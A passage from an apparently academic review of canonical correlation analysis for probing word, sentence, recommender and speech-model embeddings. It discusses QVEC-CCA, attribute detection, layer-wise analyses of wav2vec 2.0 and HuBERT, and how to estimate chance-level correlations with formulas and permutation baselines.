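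QVEC-CCA was clearly better than the similarity tests at predicting performance on metaphor and sentiment tasks. Its lead over the older QVEC is too small to mean much with 21 models, several of which are closely related. The main reason to replace QVEC is therefore its mathematical faults, not better predictions from QVEC-CCA.

The weak result for part-of-speech tagging is surprising because the labels in the table are what the tagger has to predict. With 21 models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.23 runs from about −0.2 to 0.6, so there may be no relation. One possible reason is that the tagger is a neural network that takes the whole sentence as input and can make up for weak word vectors. Another is that QVEC-CCA uses only the first component, so vectors that separate nouns from verbs very well could get a high score and still be poor at the finer distinctions where taggers make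 mistakes.

Adding the semantic columns to the grammatical ones left the figure for tagging at 0.23 but raised the figure for parsing from 0.50 to 0.63. Tsvetkov and colleagues explain that parsing, or working out how the words in a sentence depend on one another, also draws on meaning. They call their linguistic properties rather coarse and warn that the score may not be sufficient for finer-grained features. The SemCor table has a related weakness. Putting a weight of 1 on each of the 26 noun columns gives the share of a word's uses that are nouns, so the first component may mostly separate nouns from verbs and be weak evidence of whether the vectors distinguish animals from food.

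### From ranking models to detecting attributes

A group at the University of Bristol took up the method for a different purpose. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *EXTRACT*, used it to look for private information about the users of a film recommender. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Fusion of Signals in Data Embedding*, repeated the user study and added word vectors. In 2025, Guo and colleagues extended the CCA comparison to sentences. Together, the three papers cover four datasets:

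| Items | Attribute side | Embedding side |
|---|---|---|
| 6,040 users of a film-rating site | 9 yes/no columns | 50 dimensions, from ratings |
| 2,458 sentences from dialogues | 47 yes/no concepts | SBERT; OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small |
| 15,342 words | 81 yes/no suffixes | 300 dimensions, word2vec |
| 25,781 words | 20 dimensions, from WordNet's links | 300 dimensions, word2vec |

For each dataset, the researchers computed the canonical correlations, then recomputed them 50 or 100 times, shuffling the pairing of attribute rows and embeddings each time. The true pairing gave higher correlations than the shuffled pairings in all four datasets. This is good evidence of some linear relation in each case, but with thousands of items, even a weak relation can produce higher correlations than every shuffled pairing. The papers plot the correlations for each component, and the text gives the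 size of the difference only for the film users, as a ratio.

### What film ratings reveal about users

The user data come from MovieLens 1M, a public dataset in which 6,040 people gave about a million ratings, from 1 to 5, to some 3,900 films. The dataset also records each person's gender, age group and occupation. The researchers trained the embeddings without these attributes, so any demographic information in a user's vector must come from the ratings.

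The training treats every rating as a link from a user to a film. Guo and colleagues used the version with additive scoring for their 2025 result. In this version, each user, each film and each of the five ratings has its own vector. If a user gave a film a 5, training moves the sum of the user's vector and the vector for "5" closer to the film's vector. It also pushes apart false combinations, which the software makes by swapping in a random user, film or rating. After 300 epochs, or passes through the data, the researchers checked the embeddings on the 10% of ratings they had held back. The typical error was 0.88 rating points, compared with 1.26 for random vectors in *EXTRACT*.

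In the early components, these embeddings correlated with the demographic columns about three times as strongly as they did when the pairings were shuffled. The first canonical correlation between unrelated tables of this size would average about 0.12, so a threefold ratio suggests a value of roughly 0.35 to 0.4 for the real pairing.

*EXTRACT* provides a rough check. Guo and colleagues trained classifiers to predict demographics from embeddings of the same users, made with a multiplicative scoring rule instead of the additive one. On balanced data, where guessing gives 50%, the classifiers were 73% accurate for gender, about 72% and 68% for younger and older users, and 59% for occupation. If men and women form two bell curves of equal width along the classifier's direction, 73% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 with the gender label. The estimates need not agree exactly,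 because the embeddings differ, but both suggest a moderate correlation. This fits the ordinary experience that men and women tend to rate films somewhat differently but their tastes overlap a great deal.

The accuracies also show that gender and age are much easier to predict from the embeddings than occupation. This difference is visible because each attribute has its own classifier, and the first canonical correlation does not show it.

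The 2025 study also found that the correlations were about 1.5 times as high after 300 epochs of training as after 5, and Guo and colleagues conclude that training encodes more and more demographic information. If both ratios refer to the same components, the correlations after 5 epochs were already about twice the shuffled level. Much of the demographic signal therefore seems to appear very early, perhaps because broad differences in taste are among the easiest patterns to learn. Two time points are too few to tell whether the correlations were still rising at the end or had levelled off long before.

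The nine columns of the attribute table most likely hold only gender and age, although Guo and colleagues write in 2025 that they also cover occupation. Two genders and seven age groups already fill nine columns. In *EXTRACT*, the same users form 14 groups by gender and age, and 241 groups once occupation is included, which requires at least 18 occupations. A full table would therefore have at least 27 columns. The 2025 correlations are thus probably not evidence about occupation. Both 2023 papers list occupation among the attributes for CCA but do not give the number of columns.

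In the 2025 analysis, the researchers also looked at the weights for one component, the second. Those with positive weights include the attributes "female" and "age 18" and embedding dimensions 34 and 10. The attribute weights suggest a direction along which young women differ from older men. The dimension numbers are less informative because training starts from random vectors, so another run could spread the same information over other dimensions.

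*EXTRACT* aimed to remove such information as well as detect it. The researchers used a classifier, not the canonical weights, to find the direction that best separated men from women. They deleted that direction from every user's vector and ran ten iterations of this process. The gender classifier's accuracy fell from 73% to 54%, while the error in predicting ratings rose from 0.88 to 0.93. The recommender thus kept most of its accuracy without the directions that best revealed gender. The small loss doesn't show that it had been using gender, because deleting any ten directions might have had a similar effect, and the paper doesn't make that comparison.

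### Concepts in requests to an assistant

The sentences come from the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, a collection of conversations with virtual assistants. Annotations list the concepts that each sentence mentions. A request for an adventure film at a particular cinema in Newark, for example, has the concepts genre, theatre name and location. Guo and colleagues selected 2,458 sentences, each with three or four of 47 concepts.

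They obtained embeddings from two models that turn a whole sentence into one vector: a small version of SBERT, a relative of the language model BERT, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which they call GPT. For both models, the correlations between the embeddings and the concept table were higher than in any of the 100 shuffled pairings.

That result is hard to interpret for individual concepts because the 47 concepts occur in only 90 different combinations, although 16,215 combinations of three alone are possible. Genre and theatre name presumably occur together in requests about films, and other groups of concepts in requests about restaurants or flights. An embedding that encoded only the general topic of a request would then correlate with many concept columns. Shuffling also destroys the link with the topic, so the comparison cannot separate topic from concepts. Guo and colleagues mention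 a related problem, that the name of a theatre may reveal its location even if the sentence doesn't state it.

The researchers also studied the language model Llama 2, but left it out of the CCA step because its vectors have so many dimensions. More computing power would not have helped, because Llama's vectors have 4,096 dimensions and there are only 2,458 sentences. With more dimensions than items, all the canonical correlations would generally be 1, for the true pairing and for every shuffled one. The researchers suggest first reducing the dimensions with techniques that approximately preserve the distances between vectors. This would make the calculation possible, but the correlations would then depend on how many dimensions remained. OpenAI's model has 1,536 dimensions, which is also a lot for 2,458 sentences, so even its shuffled correlations must be high.

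### Suffixes, and a comparison without labels

The suffix table described earlier includes only suffixes that occur at least 10 times and words found in both MorphoLex and the word2vec vocabulary. Its correlations with word2vec were higher than those from 50 shuffled pairings. In *Compositional Fusion*, Guo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that word2vec captures word formation, from roots to suffixes.

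A more cautious reading is that word2vec, which has no access to spelling, captures only what tends to accompany a suffix. A suffix usually determines a word's part of speech, and some suffixes are also associated with certain subjects or styles, as -ization is with formal writing. These associations could fully account for the high correlations. A researcher could test whether suffixes matter beyond that by comparing words with the same part of speech but different suffixes, such as nouns in -ness and -ity.

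The researchers added the WordNet comparison to separate meaning from word form. They trained a second embedding, with 20 dimensions, on the links between WordNet entries, such as the link from *cat* to its broader category, rather than using sense classes as Tsvetkov and colleagues had. They then used CCA to compare it with the 300-dimensional word2vec embedding for 25,781 words, and the true pairing again had higher correlations than the shuffled ones.

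This comparison uses two continuous embeddings of the same words, one from news text and one from a hand-built database, and neither has named dimensions. The result shows that the embeddings have something in common but not what they share, because the canonical weights only connect one set of unnamed dimensions with another. By contrast, a component of the SemCor comparison has weights on named classes such as animal and food, which a person can read.

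The quality of the WordNet embedding also limits the conclusion. When the researchers used it to complete held-out links, the correct entry ranked first in 39% of cases and in the top ten in 43%. The embedding missed more than half of these links, so a low correlation with word2vec could reflect gaps in the WordNet embedding rather than a lack of semantic information in word2vec.

### What the researchers conclude

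The 2023 papers use CCA as a detection method in its own right. *Compositional Fusion* describes it as a quantitative measure of compositionality, meaning the extent to which an embedding is a sum of interpretable parts. It also argues that the CCA weights quantify how much each attribute contributes to the embedding. Neither claim follows from the calculation. Because CCA ignores scale, an attribute can have a large weight in a highly correlated component and still contribute very little to the embedding.

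The same paper's argument about privacy is more defensible. It may be impossible to prove that an embedding contains no information about gender, but it can be simple to show that a certain class of functions, such as linear ones, cannot extract it. CCA suits this narrower aim because low correlations would rule out easy linear access.

By 2025, the group claimed less for CCA. Guo and colleagues now treat it as the first of two steps and describe the correlations as the necessary foundation for the second, the reconstruction test for additive structure. They are right that an embedding made up of attribute vectors must correlate with the attributes, though a correlation does not show that the embedding is made up that way. But the reconstruction test does not depend on the CCA result, and the researchers ran it on Llama without one. Several of the paper's main findings, including the changes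 across SBERT's layers and over the training of BERT models, also come from reconstruction alone.

They name four limitations. The attributes reflect human categories, which may be incomplete or badly defined, so a poor fit can result from the labels rather than the embedding. Both steps detect only linear relations. The CCA step cannot handle high-dimensional embeddings such as Llama's without further processing. The data are limited to English text and two knowledge-graph benchmarks, so the results may not apply to languages with richer word formation, where suffixes express much more of the grammar.

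The group has since applied its approach to music. Guo's doctoral thesis, *Embedding Relational Representations* (February 2025), presents both correlation and additive decomposition, and extends the work to short melodic patterns, identifying composer and genre from their embeddings. *From Composition to Compositionality*, by Guo, Freedman and Lewis, studies Renaissance music for several voices. They train embeddings only on how melodic fragments follow one another, sound together or share themes, then recover held-out combinations of composer, genre and voice. The true labels do better than 100 shuffled versions on reconstruction error, cosine similarity and retrieval, the three measures used in the second step of the 2025 study. Removing the directions associated with genre selectively reduces genre information and preserves much of the musical structure, which suggests that the two are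 at least partly separable in the embedding.

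## Studies of speech model layers with one-hot labels

Word2vec gives each word a single vector, but a speech model produces a vector at each layer for about every 20 milliseconds of sound. Researchers therefore study which layers allow a weighted sum of the dimensions to pick out the sound or word being spoken. Most of these studies use wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and related models, which learn from recordings without transcripts. Convolutional layers first turn the waveform into a sequence of short frames, and then 12 or 24 transformer layers update each frame's vector with information from the rest of the recording. During training, the model learns to predict what belongs in hidden parts of the sequence.

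### From recordings to two matrices

Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) compared eleven self-supervised speech models in *Comparative Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, using a procedure that several later studies have copied. They used recordings of English audiobooks, with the start and end times of every word and phone (a single speech sound). They ran whole recordings through each model, then averaged the frame vectors within each segment to get one row of the embedding matrix per segment. They averaged all the frames in a word but only the middle third of those in a phone, because the beginning and end of a sound blend into its neighbours.

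The attribute matrix contained one-hot labels for 39 phones or 500 words. There were about 7,000 phone segments and 7,000 word segments, which gave roughly 180 examples per phone but only 14 per word. The researchers fitted the canonical weights on 80% of the segments, chose two regularisation constants on another 10%, and computed the score on the remaining 10%. They did this for three splits of each of three samples and averaged the nine scores. Each score is a projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) value, a weighted average of the canonical correlations that cannot exceed 1.

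Their earlier study of wav2vec 2.0, *Layer-Wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model* (Pasad, Chou and Livescu, 2021), had no such split and computed CCA scores on the same data used for fitting. It used CCA to compare layers with spectrograms and word vectors, and mutual information for phone and word labels. In 2022, Pasad and colleagues noted that the trends across layers were similar with and without a split. This suggests that the peaks are in the right layers, but the scores could still be inflated. With 500 label columns, 768 embedding dimensions in the smaller models and about 5,600 segments for fitting, chance alone can produce sizeable correlations in the fitting data.

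Studies also differ in whether they average the frames. Pasad, Chien and colleagues (2023) found in *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* that a word's centre frame correlated with word identity as highly as the average over the whole word. For phones, *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* (2026) uses the centre frame because adding and subtracting phone vectors works more reliably there. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) averages over the entire phone, including the edges that the 2022 procedure leaves out.

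### Where phones and words peak

Wav2vec 2.0 learns to pick out the original convolutional features of a hidden stretch of audio from a set of decoys. Its phone and word scores peak in the intermediate layers and drop in the highest ones. XLSR-53, a multilingual model trained in a similar way, follows the same pattern. HuBERT instead learns to predict cluster numbers, which come from grouping the vectors in an intermediate layer of an earlier HuBERT. Its phone and word scores peak in later layers than those of wav2vec 2.0. The same is true of WavLM and AV-HuBERT, which also predict clusters of intermediate vectors.

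Pasad and colleagues also compared every transformer layer with the convolutional output that enters the first one. In wav2vec 2.0, the similarity falls towards the middle of the stack and rises again near the end, much as in an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. This suggests that the phone and word scores fall because the last layers prepare a prediction of local acoustic features, which include much that is irrelevant to identifying the phone or word. Pasad (2025), in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, added Whisper, which learns from transcribed speech. Its word scores rise all the way to the last encoder layer, as would be expected if the last layers specialise in the training task.

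To test whether the architecture alone could produce such patterns, the researchers ran the same analysis on models with random, untrained weights. In these models the vectors changed little from one transformer layer to the next, so the peaks and drops in the trained models are a result of training. An untrained network can still score above zero because random layers pass on information about the sound. In the convolutional layers, the untrained models' correlation with spectrogram features did vary with depth, probably because convolution resembles the filtering that produces a spectrogram. This correlation was no higher than the lowest values for the trained models.

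### Objective or target

Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT differ in both their training objective (choosing among decoys or classifying) and their target (features learned during training or fixed clusters). The 2022 comparison used finished models from different laboratories, so it could not separate the effects of these two differences. Pasad and colleagues suspected that the target was the cause, because earlier work had found that the phonetic peak is at a lower layer after the first round of HuBERT training, in which the clusters come from simple acoustic features.

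In *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, Huo and Dunbar tested this by training HuBERT with each objective in each of two rounds, always for 250,000 updates. Both second-round models used the same clusters, taken from layer 6 of the first-round HuBERT. The word scores differed much more between rounds than between objectives. With either objective, first-round scores peaked at about 0.6 in layers 6 and 7 and fell nearly to their initial level by the last layer, as they do in wav2vec 2.0. Second-round scores peaked at about 0.66 in layer 9 and fell much less.

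Total training time does not explain this, because a wav2vec 2.0 model trained for 500,000 updates behaved like the first-round models. The number of clusters is harder to rule out, since it rose from 100 to 500 between the rounds. A third round kept 500 clusters but took them from a deeper layer. Word scores rose further, though phone scores did not. The source of the clusters therefore seems to matter apart from their number, at least for words.

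Huo and Dunbar also used one-hot labels for speakers, with one average vector per recording. Correlation with speaker identity in the final layers fell with each round. They suggest that the original acoustic features already reduce differences between voices, and that each training example contains only one speaker, so training never requires comparing voices. These findings apply to the smaller, 12-layer versions of the models.

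Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, reached the same conclusion with classifiers instead of CCA. They trained both rounds of HuBERT and saved the model at many points during training. After 250,000 updates in the first round, phone classification worked best from layer 5. After 250,000 updates in the second, which started again from random weights, it worked best from layer 9. A purely linear classifier gave the same two layers. The best layer for predicting absolute pitch did not change with the training target; it was layer 1 at every point in training. The agreement with Huo and Dunbar is good evidence that the shift in the best layer for phones is a property of the models, not of CCA.

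### Choosing layers for a task

Finding these peaks is useful because developers often keep a speech model fixed, train a small predictor on its vectors, and must choose which layer to use. To test whether the layers with the highest CCA scores were also the best for such predictors, Pasad and colleagues trained a separate predictor on each layer of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT for tasks such as speech recognition and identifying the intent of a spoken command. Across ten combinations of task and model, the mean rank correlation between the CCA scores for words and task performance was 0.90.

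A common alternative is to train the predictor on a weighted mixture of all layers and use the learned weights to measure how useful each layer is. These weights had a mean rank correlation of only 0.66 with the performance of individual layers, although the weights, unlike the word scores, were trained for the task. For speech recognition, the best single layer also outperformed the mixture by 4 to 9% in three of the four models.

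The 0.90 is easy to overinterpret because it comes from rankings within one model at a time, and neighbouring layers are so similar that a dozen layers provide much less evidence than a dozen separate models would. Layers 22 and 24 of the large wav2vec 2.0 also had a fairly good phone score of 0.6, but the speech recognisers trained on them did not converge.

The low scores in the top layers of wav2vec 2.0 also suggested a change to fine-tuning, in which developers continue training the model itself on transcribed speech. If the last layers hold little that is useful for recognition, it may help to replace their weights with random ones before fine-tuning. In the version of this experiment that Pasad reports, resetting the last three of 12 layers reduced the word error rate from 49.0% to 44.1% with only ten minutes of transcribed speech. With ten hours, resetting just the last layer reduced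 it from 11.3% to 10.9%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the layers and the result improved.

Other groups have used the scores to test claims about new designs. Multi-resolution HuBERT processes some of its layers at a slower frame rate, on the theory that longer frames capture larger units such as words. *An Empirical Analysis of Speech Self-Supervised Learning at Multiple Resolutions* (Clark, Cevoli and colleagues, 2024) found no difference in word scores between versions with and without the slower layers. The full model does have an extra peak in the middle, but this disappeared in a version without the additional training loss applied there. Speech recognition error rates were consistent with these results, at 5.85% for the full design, 5.82% without the slower frame rate and 6.35% without the additional loss.

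High scores were less informative in *An Exploration of Mamba for Speech Self-Supervised Models* (Lin, Kuo and colleagues, 2025), which replaced HuBERT's transformer layers with Mamba, an architecture that needs less computation for long recordings. The phone scores of all the models peaked at similarly high values, at or near the last layer. Yet after fine-tuning on short recordings, the error rate was 13.37% for a Mamba model and 11.86% for a transformer of the same size. Peak scores are therefore of little use for predicting which of two models will be better after further training.

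Scores also depend on who is speaking. *Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models on Children's Speech and Infant Vocalizations* (Li, Hasegawa-Johnson and McElwain, 2024) applied the procedure to adults, children aged 8 to 10 and children aged 1 to 4, with about 30,000 phone segments for each group. It concluded that none of its three pre-trained models encoded the phones of the youngest group, not even one trained on 4,300 hours of home recordings from families with children under 5. Fine-tuning the models directly on the youngest children's speech also failed. Fine-tuning on adults first, then older children and then the youngest succeeded, but the phone error rate was still about 59%. The labels may account for part of the low CCA score. An automatic aligner set the phone boundaries, and if it misplaces them in toddlers' unclear speech, the averaged frames will belong to the wrong sounds.

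### Parts of speech and word senses

One-hot word labels treat every pair of words as equally different. To find out what the layers encode about words, Pasad and colleagues replaced these labels in 2023 with the part-of-speech and word-sense tables that Tsvetkov and colleagues had built for word vectors. They averaged the frames of each of 364,000 spoken words and scored ten models. They also compared the layers with learned vectors that represent how words sound.

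In wav2vec 2.0, the scores for pronunciation, parts of speech and senses all peaked in layers 5 to 7 of the smaller model and layers 8 to 11 of the larger one. In the models that predict clusters, they peaked in much higher layers. Scores for pronunciation peaked in lower layers than those for parts of speech and senses. In the smaller models, the same layers were best for parts of speech and senses. In the larger models, the peak was sharper for senses than for parts of speech.

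These results are weaker evidence about grammar and meaning than they may seem. The tables have one row per word type, so every spoken instance of *light* gets the same proportions of noun, adjective and verb uses, whatever its role in the sentence. A layer that only recognises many common words by their sound would also correlate with their typical parts of speech. Testing on words that don't occur in the fitting data would help, as would labelling each occurrence by its actual role.

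In the 2023 study, several models had similar word scores but differed widely when the researchers used the distance between two averaged vectors to decide whether two segments were the same word. The gap narrowed when they compared the segments frame by frame, and again when they trained a small network on the frames, which gave average precisions of 0.93 for the smaller wav2vec 2.0 and 0.95 for the smaller WavLM. CCA can find word information in directions with little variance, where it hardly affects distances. Words can therefore be equally easy to extract linearly from two models' embeddings even if only one model places recordings of the same word close together.

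### Other tools on the same labels

Pasad compared CCA with four other methods on phone labels, word labels and sense attributes. The comparison used the smaller and larger versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and data2vec. Data2vec is a related model trained to predict an average of its own upper layers.

| Method | What it measures | Time for word labels |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | weighted average of canonical correlations | 4.3 s |
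| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | similarity of the two tables without whitening | 0.6 s |
| Procrustes distance | mismatch left after the best rotation of one table onto the other | 0.3 s |
| Mutual information | how much an embedding's cluster reveals about its label | 129 s |
| Linear classification | share of labels that a linear classifier predicts correctly | 85 s |

The times are for one run on one layer with an ordinary processor. Mutual information and linear classification need discrete labels, so they could not handle the sense attributes.

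All the methods gave similar curves across the layers of the smaller wav2vec 2.0 with word labels, but they disagreed on the smaller data2vec with phone labels. For data2vec, CCA and linear classification had two peaks, while CKA, Procrustes distance and mutual information had a single peak at layer 4 and then declined. A claim about a single phonetic layer in that model would therefore depend on the choice of method. The measures also disagreed in *[b] = [d]* (2026), which tests whether differences between phones behave like fixed vectors. One peaked in the final layer and the other usually peaked in the middle.

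The variants of CCA mostly agreed, except for the first canonical correlation on its own, which was high in every layer for phone and word labels. With one-hot labels, CCA can put all the weight on a single phone, so one easily distinguished sound is enough to produce a high value. Pasad therefore considers the first correlation invalid as a measure for discrete labels. For the sense attributes, it followed the same trend as the other variants, so this objection applies less to QVEC-CCA, whose tables contain proportions rather than one-hot labels.

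CKA never exceeded 0.4 for phones and words or 0.2 for senses, probably in part because of how it treats variance. CKA is 1 only if the tables match after a rotation and a change of overall scale. One-hot labels for equally common phones have the same variance in all 38 independent directions, but embeddings usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so CKA can be low even if every phone can be read perfectly from the embeddings. Procrustes distance failed on the sense attributes. Its similarity scores were near zero in all layers, and some were negative, which should be impossible. Pasad attributes this to numerical instability or a mismatch between the tables.

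Linear classification had the opposite problem. It classified words almost perfectly in most layers of data2vec. None of the other methods showed this, and Pasad does not explain it. One likely reason is that accuracy stops rising once the categories no longer overlap, whereas a canonical correlation also depends on how tightly each category clusters. In the earlier eight-item example, a threshold at 0 on $u_2$ separates the two values of $a_2$ without error, but the correlation is 0.894.

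PWCCA and linear classification predicted task performance better than CKA and mutual information did. Across different models, PWCCA had an advantage over classification, because many layers with equally high classification accuracy performed differently on the tasks. PWCCA's phone scores were less reliable, mainly because of data2vec. Pasad recommends PWCCA on these grounds, but notes that the comparison covers only four tasks with one type of predictor for each. The recommendation is sound for choosing a layer. However, the results don't show that PWCCA gives the most accurate account of what a layer contains, since a measure can predict performance on those four tasks well and still miss information they don't need.

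## How high the correlations go by chance

CCA finds correlations even between unrelated tables of data, and how high they go depends on the numbers of items, attributes and embedding dimensions. Depending on these numbers, a canonical correlation of 0.5 can be strong evidence of a relation between labels and embeddings or no evidence at all.

### Why unrelated tables correlate

Suppose a researcher gives each of 2,458 sentences a yes/no label by tossing a coin. Each embedding dimension will still correlate slightly with the label by chance, typically by about 0.02. CCA weights the dimensions to make their combined correlation with the label as high as possible. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, their squared correlations with the label add up, and each contributes 1/2,457 on average. An embedding with 384 dimensions will therefore account for about 16% of the label's variance, which is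 a correlation of 0.40. With 1,536 dimensions the correlation is 0.79. Several random labels give even higher values, because CCA also weights the labels to maximise the correlation.

With enough embedding dimensions the fit becomes perfect, as it did for the fruit fly images. The entries of a centred column add up to 0, so the columns for $n$ items lie in a space of $n-1$ dimensions. An embedding with $n-1$ independent dimensions spans that space, so it can fit any labels exactly.

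Some correlations reach 1 earlier, once the dimensions of the attribute space and the embedding space add up to more than $n-1$. The two spaces must then overlap, just as two planes through the same point in three-dimensional space always share a line. *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, a review of the theory by Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), gives one perfect correlation for each dimension above $n-1$. With 2,458 sentences and 47 independent concept columns, the first perfect correlation appears at 2,411 embedding dimensions, and all 47 are perfect from 2,457 dimensions on.

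### A formula for the chance level

Let $c_1$ be the number of independent attribute columns divided by the number of items, and $c_2$ the number of embedding dimensions divided by the number of items. For large unrelated tables, the highest canonical correlation is close to

$$\sqrt{c_1(1-c_2)} + \sqrt{c_2(1-c_1)}$$

and the lowest is close to the difference between the two roots. The other correlations spread out between these limits in a pattern called the Wachter distribution. Bykhovskaya and Gorin illustrate it with a simulation of 500 items and two unrelated tables of 100 and 150 columns. By the formula, the correlations in such data run from 0.86 down to 0.12, although all the true correlations are 0.

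If both tables have far fewer columns than there are items, the formula simplifies to $(\sqrt{p}+\sqrt{q})/\sqrt{n}$ for $p$ attributes and $q$ dimensions. Halving the chance level then takes four times as many items.

The table applies the full formula to the designs described earlier.

| Comparison | Items | Independent columns, narrower table | Columns, wider table | Highest by chance | Lowest by chance |
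|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film users, gender and age | 6,040 | 7 | 50 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Words, WordNet embedding | 25,781 | 20 | 300 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Words, suffixes | 15,342 | 81 | 300 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Sentences, SBERT | 2,458 | 47 | 384 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Sentences, OpenAI | 2,458 | 47 | 1,536 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Sentences, Llama 2 | 2,458 | 47 | 4,096 | 1 | 1 |

A correlation of 0.5 would be far above chance for the film users but slightly below it for the SBERT sentences. A researcher would need roughly 210,000 sentences to lower the chance level for OpenAI's embeddings to 0.1.

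Guo and colleagues plot the correlations of their shuffled pairings component by component. The formula predicts a high, fairly flat shuffled curve for OpenAI's embeddings, falling only from 0.87 to 0.70 over the 47 components, and a curve close to the bottom of the plot for the film users. The only comparison they give in numbers is for film users, whose true pairings have three times the correlation of the shuffled ones in the early components. The sentences could not reach that ratio because no correlation can exceed 1, which limits the true pairing to 1.9 times the chance level with SBERT and 1.15 times with OpenAI's model. Ratios to the shuffled level are therefore a poor way to compare datasets.

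The formula assumes that the two tables are unrelated, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and the data are normal. It holds in the limit where the numbers of items, attributes and dimensions all grow in fixed proportions, with $c_1 + c_2$ below 1. The columns within a table may correlate in any way, since invertible linear mixing of those columns doesn't change the canonical correlations.

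Yes/no labels are not normal, but this is less of a problem here than in the textbook significance tests. The proof in the review requires only one of the tables to be normal and can treat the other as fixed, so the labels could follow any pattern if the embeddings were normal. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) derives the same limit without assuming normality, for tables with independent entries whose extreme values are rare enough. Under a similar condition, Yang (2020) proves how the highest correlation fluctuates around the limit in *Sample canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional random vectors*.

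Rare attributes fit these conditions poorly. If a suffix occurs in 10 of 15,342 words, each 1 in its column is about 39 standard deviations from the mean. Real embeddings are also not exactly normal, and related words or sentences are not independent draws. The formula is best used to plan a study and spot hopeless designs, followed by a test on the actual data.

### One score, different numbers of dimensions

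QVEC-CCA, the score that Tsvetkov and colleagues proposed for ranking word vectors, has the same problem. They criticized the older QVEC partly because its total grows with the number of dimensions. QVEC-CCA uses the first canonical correlation, which cannot exceed 1, but its chance level also grows with the number of dimensions. With 4,199 words and 41 word classes, unrelated vectors would score about 0.36 with 300 dimensions and 0.57 with 1,000.

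The effect on good vectors is smaller. Bykhovskaya and Gorin give a formula for the case in which the tables share exactly one component with true correlation $\rho$ and all the data are normal. In the notation used here, the squared correlation that CCA finds is close to

$$\frac{\big(c_1 + (1-c_1)\rho^2\big)\big(c_2 + (1-c_2)\rho^2\big)}{\rho^2}$$

If the true correlation were 0.8, QVEC-CCA would be 0.82 with 300 dimensions and 0.85 with 1,000, even if the extra 700 dimensions were pure noise. This difference is still enough to change a ranking of similar models. Rankings of vectors with the same number of dimensions do not have this problem, because the chance level is the same for all of them.

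The formula above holds only if the relation is strong enough, namely if

$$\rho^2 > \sqrt{\frac{c_1 c_2}{(1-c_1)(1-c_2)}}$$

If the true correlation is below this threshold, the highest correlation has the same limit as for unrelated tables. The threshold is about 0.06 for the film users, 0.25 for the SBERT sentences and 0.42 for the OpenAI sentences. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.62 with SBERT's 384 dimensions, clearly above the chance level of 0.52. With OpenAI's 1,536 dimensions, it would appear as 0.872, barely above the chance level of 0.868. A longer embedding may well contain more information about the concepts, but this is much harder to show with the same sentences.

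### Shuffling the pairs

A permutation baseline measures the chance level on the data themselves. For the first canonical correlation, the procedure is:

1. Run CCA on the true pairing and record the correlation.
2. Put the rows of the attribute matrix in a random order and leave the embedding matrix as it is, so that each item gets the attributes of a random other item.
3. Run CCA again from the beginning, with new weights, and record the correlation.
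4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Count the shuffled correlations that are at least as high as the true one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the p-value.

Refitting the weights in step 3 is essential. If the researcher kept the old weights, the shuffled correlations would be close to 0, and the correlation for the true pairing would look high by comparison even if the labels were random.

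Shuffling preserves everything inside each table. Each suffix is as common as before, the same suffixes occur together, and the embeddings keep their geometry. $C_{AA}$ and $C_{UU}$ stay the same, and only $C_{AU}$ changes. So the baseline accounts for rare attributes, redundant columns and non-normal embeddings, which the formula can only approximate.

Under the null hypothesis, attributes and embeddings are independent, so the actual pairing is one more random pairing. Its correlation is equally likely to take any rank among the actual and shuffled correlations. This is why the p-value formula adds 1 to both counts. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/101 (0.0099) with 100 shuffles and 1/51 (0.0196) with 50.

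Guo and colleagues (2023) treat a true pairing that beats all 100 shuffles as significant at the 1% level, which is correct by a narrow margin. Both word comparisons in the 2025 study used 50 shuffles, so they can reach the 2% level but not the 1% level. Because this limit comes from the number of shuffles, the relation between suffixes and word2vec may still be stronger than the one between film ratings and demographics.

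A true pairing can also beat every shuffle with a correlation only slightly above chance. For the SBERT sentences, the chance level is 0.52, and the theory of these fluctuations implies that the highest correlation varies from shuffle to shuffle with a standard deviation of only about 0.006. A true pairing with a correlation of 0.54 would therefore almost certainly beat all 100 shuffles. Reports should give the shuffled correlations alongside the p-value.

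The simple shuffle is valid only for the first canonical correlation. Winkler and colleagues show that it produces too many false positives for later correlations, which need a different shuffling scheme.

### Items that are nearly copies

Shuffling rows assumes that under the null hypothesis any item could have had any other item's attributes. Near-duplicates break this assumption because they share both their attributes and their embeddings.

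Suppose a dataset of 2,400 sentences contains only 600 distinct ones, each appearing four times with the same labels, and those labels are random. CCA gives the same correlations on all 2,400 rows as on the 600 distinct ones, because copying every row equally often doesn't change the means or covariances. With 47 concepts and 384 dimensions, the highest correlation would be about 0.94. But shuffling all 2,400 rows separates the copies and gives a baseline of about 0.52, so the random labels would wrongly appear to be very strongly related to the embeddings.

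Real data are rarely this extreme, but requests to a virtual assistant often repeat the same wording with a different city or date. The suffix table has a milder form of the problem. *Weightier*, *weightiest* and *weightily* share the suffix -t as well as a root, and their embeddings are probably similar because of the root. In speech data, segments from the same recording share a voice and background noise.

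The remedy is to keep the groups intact when shuffling. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) recommends either shuffling only within groups or exchanging whole groups. Shuffling suffixes among words with the same root tests whether suffixes are related to the embedding beyond what the root explains. Exchanging whole word families tests whether there is any relation at all, without counting each member of a family as separate evidence.

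### Held-out correlations and ridge regularisation

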